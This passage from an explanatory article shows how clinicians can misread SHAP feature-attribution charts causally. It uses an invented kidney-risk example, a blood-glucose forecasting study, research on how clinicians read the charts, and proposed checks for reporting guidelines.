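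Developers sometimes build models from data on only patients who received the treatment. A review of models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs or heart, found that all 58 studies had done this. The stated aim of 11 studies was to help decide which new patients should start the treatment, although their data didn't include patients whom doctors had judged unsuitable for it.

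Such misreadings can affect policy. Van Geloven and colleagues report that the low COVID-19 death rate among smokers in the OpenSAFELY model nearly led France to exclude smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

For treatment decisions, they recommend a different kind of model, which they call prediction under interventions. It estimates the risk under each option, using causal methods and data on why patients did or did not receive the treatment. The patient then has two risks to compare for one decision, whereas causal versions of SHAP divide one prediction among many predictors.

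### Five questions about a patient's chart

Most SHAP charts explain ordinary prediction models, and doctors can easily misread smoking on them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, used the health check-ups of 4,465 people aged 35 to 45 to predict calcium in the coronary arteries, an early sign of heart disease. In the training data, 40% of people with calcium smoked, compared with 18% of those without it, so the odds of calcium were about three times as high in smokers. Yet smoking was not among the five highest-ranked predictors, which were age, sex, hypertension, pulse and fatty liver disease. Pulse ranked fourth, although its median was almost the same in people with and without calcium (79 and 80 beats per minute).

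Smoking may have ranked low because the model also contains hypertension and both blood-pressure readings. It may also have lost credit to sex, since 87% of the people with calcium were men and Chinese men smoke far more than women. That loss would be appropriate, because sex is a confounder here. Only a fifth of the participants smoked, which also lowers the average. The ranking alone doesn't show which of these reasons apply. Li and colleagues warn several times that SHAP values are not causal effects, but they intend the model to support lifestyle counselling, and their discussion of the individual predictors has no paragraph on smoking.

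A reader can investigate a low-ranked predictor by asking five questions:

1. Does anything else in the model lie downstream of it?
2. Does the model contain a near-duplicate of it?
3. Which version of SHAP did the authors use?
4. What does a model without the intermediate variable show?
5. What do trials or causal studies say about changing it?

The invented chart below shows marginal SHAP values, on the log-odds scale, for a logistic regression's estimate of a 60-year-old man's ten-year risk of kidney disease. In this example, a quarter of the population smokes.

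| Predictor | His value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | −2.20 (10%) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 160 mmHg | +0.60 |
| Age | 60 | +0.30 |
| Family history of kidney disease | none | −0.10 |
| Pack-years of smoking | 30 | +0.10 |
| Current smoker | yes | +0.05 |
| His prediction | | −1.25 (22%) |

A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for one year. Age and smoking can both raise blood pressure, so the bars for age and the two smoking variables may be short because part of their effect is in the bar for blood pressure. Blood pressure doesn't affect any other predictor in this model, so its own bar isn't shortened in this way.

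"Pack-years" and "current smoker" overlap, and their shares add up to 0.15. This total is well below blood pressure's share but three times the share of "current smoker" alone.

Near-duplicates are not always so obvious from their names. In the model of live births after assisted reproduction, embryo quality has a global importance of 0.451 and the number of embryos transferred has 0.143. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* scores embryo quality from 1 to 5 for each treatment cycle. Scores of 1 and 3 mean that doctors transferred one embryo, and scores of 2, 4 and 5 mean that they transferred two, so the score determines the number exactly. A reader who took 0.143 as the model's whole reliance on the number of embryos would miss any reliance that comes through the quality score. Checking each variable's definition is sometimes the only way to find this kind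 of overlap.

The invented chart uses marginal SHAP, so the bars for smoking show only how the model uses the two smoking variables directly. A reader should assume the same of a chart published without naming the version of SHAP, such as the one for the dementia tool.

Suppose the developer now refits the model without blood pressure and with "current smoker" as the only smoking variable. The coefficient for smoking is 0.60, which gives this man a SHAP value of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. His bar for age grows from 0.30 to 0.40, because age also acts through blood pressure. If the average prediction stays at −2.20, his estimate is −1.45, or 19%. This is lower than before because the model no longer takes his high blood pressure into account. A non-smoker of the same age and family history has an estimate of 11%.

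The bar for smoking has gone from 0.15 to 0.45, so SHAP had been assigning most of its credit to blood pressure. This doesn't show that smoking causes the difference between 19% and 11%, since a confounder such as heavy drinking could account for some of it. The man's risk also wouldn't fall to 11% if he stopped now, because he has already smoked for decades.

The last question therefore requires evidence from outside the model. Randomised trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks, but a reader would still need to check whether this holds for kidney disease. Researchers can't assign people to smoke for thirty years, so much of the evidence on smoking comes from following people who quit and people who don't, and adjusting for the differences between them. Trials of programmes that help people quit can add to this evidence. If good evidence of this kind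 exists, it should outweigh the chart.

### What to tell the patient

A doctor explaining this man's chart to him could easily make any of the three kinds of false statement that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) found in published papers. The doctor might say that a predictor caused the prediction, that raising the predictor by one unit would change the prediction by the predictor's SHAP value, or that a higher-ranked predictor is more important for the underlying disease.

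| On the chart | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short bar for smoking | "Once your blood pressure was known, smoking changed the estimate little." | "Smoking does not matter for you." |
| Long bar for blood pressure | "Your blood pressure is the main reason why the estimate is above average." | "Treatment that brings your blood pressure down to average will cut your risk from 22% to 14%." |
| Blood pressure ranked above smoking | "The model relies more on your blood pressure than on your smoking." | "Your blood pressure is a bigger danger to you than smoking." |
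| A medication raises the estimate | "People who take this drug are often at higher risk to begin with." | "This drug is raising your risk." |

The 14% comes from subtracting blood pressure's contribution of 0.60 from his log-odds, which leaves −1.85. This is the model's output for someone who had average blood pressure all along, and it may not apply to a man whose pressure falls after years of hypertension.

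The correct sentence about smoking can still mislead if the doctor stops there, because the patient may hear it as permission to keep smoking. The doctor could add, "Smoking may be part of why your blood pressure is high, and this chart can't tell us what you would gain by stopping." Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the calculator would not help motivate the patient, because the estimate would fall only from 22% to 21%.

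Bars for predictors that lower the estimate need the same care. Martin and Haufe point out that a predictor can have a negative share because it lowers the outcome itself, or because it explains another reading, as a large breakfast explains high blood glucose. The doctor needs medical knowledge to tell which applies.

### Finding out what a model relies on

SHAP is better suited to checking the model itself. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, used it to choose between two neural networks that forecast the blood glucose of a woman with type 1 diabetes. Both were trained on six weeks of her glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake. One network used the raw doses and meals. The other first used standard curves to convert them into estimates of how much insulin was still active and how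 much carbohydrate she had yet to absorb.

The two networks were about equally accurate over ten further days. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, the typical error (the root-mean-square error) was 21.4 mg/dL for the raw network and 21.7 for the other. But their SHAP values differed greatly. In the raw network, insulin tended to raise the predicted glucose. People with diabetes usually inject insulin when they eat, in proportion to the meal, so the network had associated injections with the rise in glucose after meals. In the other network, insulin lowered the prediction and carbohydrates raised it.

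This matters if software uses the forecast to recommend insulin. The researchers' algorithm considered a correction two hours after a meal if glucose was above 180 mg/dL, and chose the dose with the lowest cost:

cost = (predicted glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose²

Suppose a network predicts a glucose of 200 with no extra insulin and 205 with one extra unit. The costs are 6,400 and 7,235, so the algorithm recommends no extra insulin. If a network wrongly predicts that every injection raises glucose, the algorithm will always make this recommendation when glucose is high, because each dose increases both terms of the cost.

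The researchers then simulated what would have happened after five of the woman's meals. With the raw network, the algorithm never recommended a correction, and her glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for a median of 60.9% of the time, the same as in the original data. With the other network and 30-minute forecasts, the median was 80.7%. The test was small, used one carefully selected patient, and relied on a physiological model in which insulin lowers glucose. Still, it shows that two equally accurate models can lead to very different treatment.

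The check worked because insulin's effect was already known. Prendin and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP is unsuitable for causal inference and can reveal such errors only in combination with physiological knowledge. For example, exercise might make carbohydrates appear to lower glucose, and SHAP would then reproduce that pattern. Even when the direction of an effect is correct, a dose based on it may be wrong.

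Whether a strange SHAP value is a fault depends on how people will use the model. The reversed effect of age in the kidney simulation was acceptable because that model only estimated risk for similar hospital patients. A reversed effect of insulin is dangerous here because the software compares forecasts for different doses.

Other researchers use SHAP to compare a model with textbook knowledge. The model in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from electrocardiograms. Its SHAP rankings emphasize the voltage and T-wave patterns that cardiologists also look for. This overlap is reassuring in a diagnostic model because cardiologists can confirm that it uses signs of the disease and not, say, a quirk of one hospital's equipment.

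Another way to learn what a model relies on is to compare versions of it with different inputs. In the study of live births, a model restricted to information available before treatment had an AUROC of 0.693, almost the same as a simple logistic regression (0.691). Adding information about the embryos raised it to 0.761. This comparison shows, as the SHAP ranking could not, that the gain came from the embryo data and not from the more complicated algorithm.

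### How clinicians and others read the charts

Studies of how people read these explanations have mostly measured preference, trust or acceptance. *EUCA* (2021) provides direct evidence of causal misreading. It showed ordinary users bar charts of feature importance for tasks such as valuing a house. Some users assumed that the bars represented causes, and some treated the features as independent. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether such explanations improved people's decisions. They found only marginal benefit, and in some cases the explanations made decisions worse.

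Among clinicians, the designs vary widely:

| Study | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) | 63 surgeons and physicians | Made decisions about blood products before surgery, before and after seeing advice in one of three formats |
| *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) | 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians | Completed eight assessments each on their understanding of marginal SHAP values |
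| *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* | 206 clinicians | Evaluated three kinds of SHAP chart for predicting intubation |
| *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* | 12 cardiologists | Rated reports on heart rhythms based on SHAP |

In the study of blood products, clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP alone or no explanation. A clinical explanation may help doctors notice a sound recommendation, but it may also supply a causal story that the SHAP values don't support. Of the 12 cardiologists, 11 agreed that the SHAP reports increased their trust, but this doesn't measure whether they read the reports correctly.

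One of the cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said they didn't know what a SHAP value was and asked for an explanation, although most found the charts intuitive after a short introduction. Many liked the charts because the top predictors matched their experience. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, about a tool for people with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation.

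A chart doesn't always change behaviour. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) describes earlier research on British GPs using QCancer, a cancer risk calculator. Its estimates changed their inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time but reversed the decision only 3% of the time. In a follow-up, a chart showing each predictor's weight did not increase their trust in the calculator or their use of its advice.

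Researchers could measure how often clinicians take a short bar to mean that a habit is harmless by showing them a chart like the kidney patient's and asking what he would gain by quitting. Ratings of clarity or trust don't measure this, because a clinician who misreads the chart may still find it clear.

### Explanation or validation

*Integrating Feature Selection, Machine Learning, and SHAP Explainability*, a paper on predicting severe pancreatitis, notes that SHAP often ranks well-known risk factors highly, and takes this as a sign that the models capture "real pathophysiologic risk signals". Agreement with known risk factors is weaker evidence than it seems, because these factors are usually associated with the outcome, and a model trained on associations will find many of them whether or not it represents how the disease develops. Proxies can look just as familiar, so a nephrologist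 might not be surprised to see insulin at the top of a ranking for kidney disease.

Other papers now include caveats, sometimes alongside promises of actionable explanations. The live-birth study warns against reading the importance of embryo quality causally, but its introduction promises "clinically actionable explanations". *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* acknowledges that clinicians without training can misinterpret SHAP and that the study did not test how clinicians understand it. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a research hub on AI in healthcare, says that such methods explain "the model, not the world".

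*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026), from Utrecht, goes further and argues that explanations are the wrong basis for trusting a model. People find it hard not to read explanations causally, so a clinician may trust a poor model because its explanation confirms what they already believe, or dismiss a good one because its explanation doesn't. The paper proposes basing trust on rigorous validation and on studies of how using the model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

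The kidney simulation supports the Utrecht group's concern about dismissing good models, since the model predicted well despite its reversed effect of age. The glucose study is harder to reconcile with their view. Ordinary validation gave no reason to prefer the safer network, and SHAP exposed the fault before anyone used the model. However, the simulated treatment showed how much the fault mattered, and that kind of test is close to the impact studies the group wants. SHAP is useful as a quick early check, but a developer who relies on it alone will miss faults that look plausible, such as the advertising that seemed to increase renewals.

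Reporting guidelines leave much of this to the authors. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, sets out what a report on a clinical prediction model should contain. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, observe that it and the related guideline PROBAST+AI concentrate on complete reporting and the risk of bias, and have less to offer on checking explanations. They propose three additional checks:

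- confirming that explanations are available for the whole cohort and for single patients, and make clinical sense
- repeating the SHAP analysis on, for example, 1,000 resamples of the data to see whether the ranking is stable
- assessing whether the influential predictors have a plausible causal role, ideally with a causal graph

The stability check would catch rankings that depend on a random seed. A model can fail the plausibility check and still predict accurately, a weakness the Utrecht paper describes. The plausibility check also covers only the influential predictors, so it would miss an upstream cause at the bottom of the ranking. Applying the causal graph to the low-ranked predictors as well would fix this with little extra work.

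Van Geloven and colleagues want the guidelines to cover treatment explicitly. Developers would state which patients a model is for and under which treatment conditions its predictions hold, and a model meant to guide treatment would have to estimate the risk under each option. Such a model is harder to validate because researchers see each patient's outcome under only one option. The evaluation therefore needs causal assumptions of its own.
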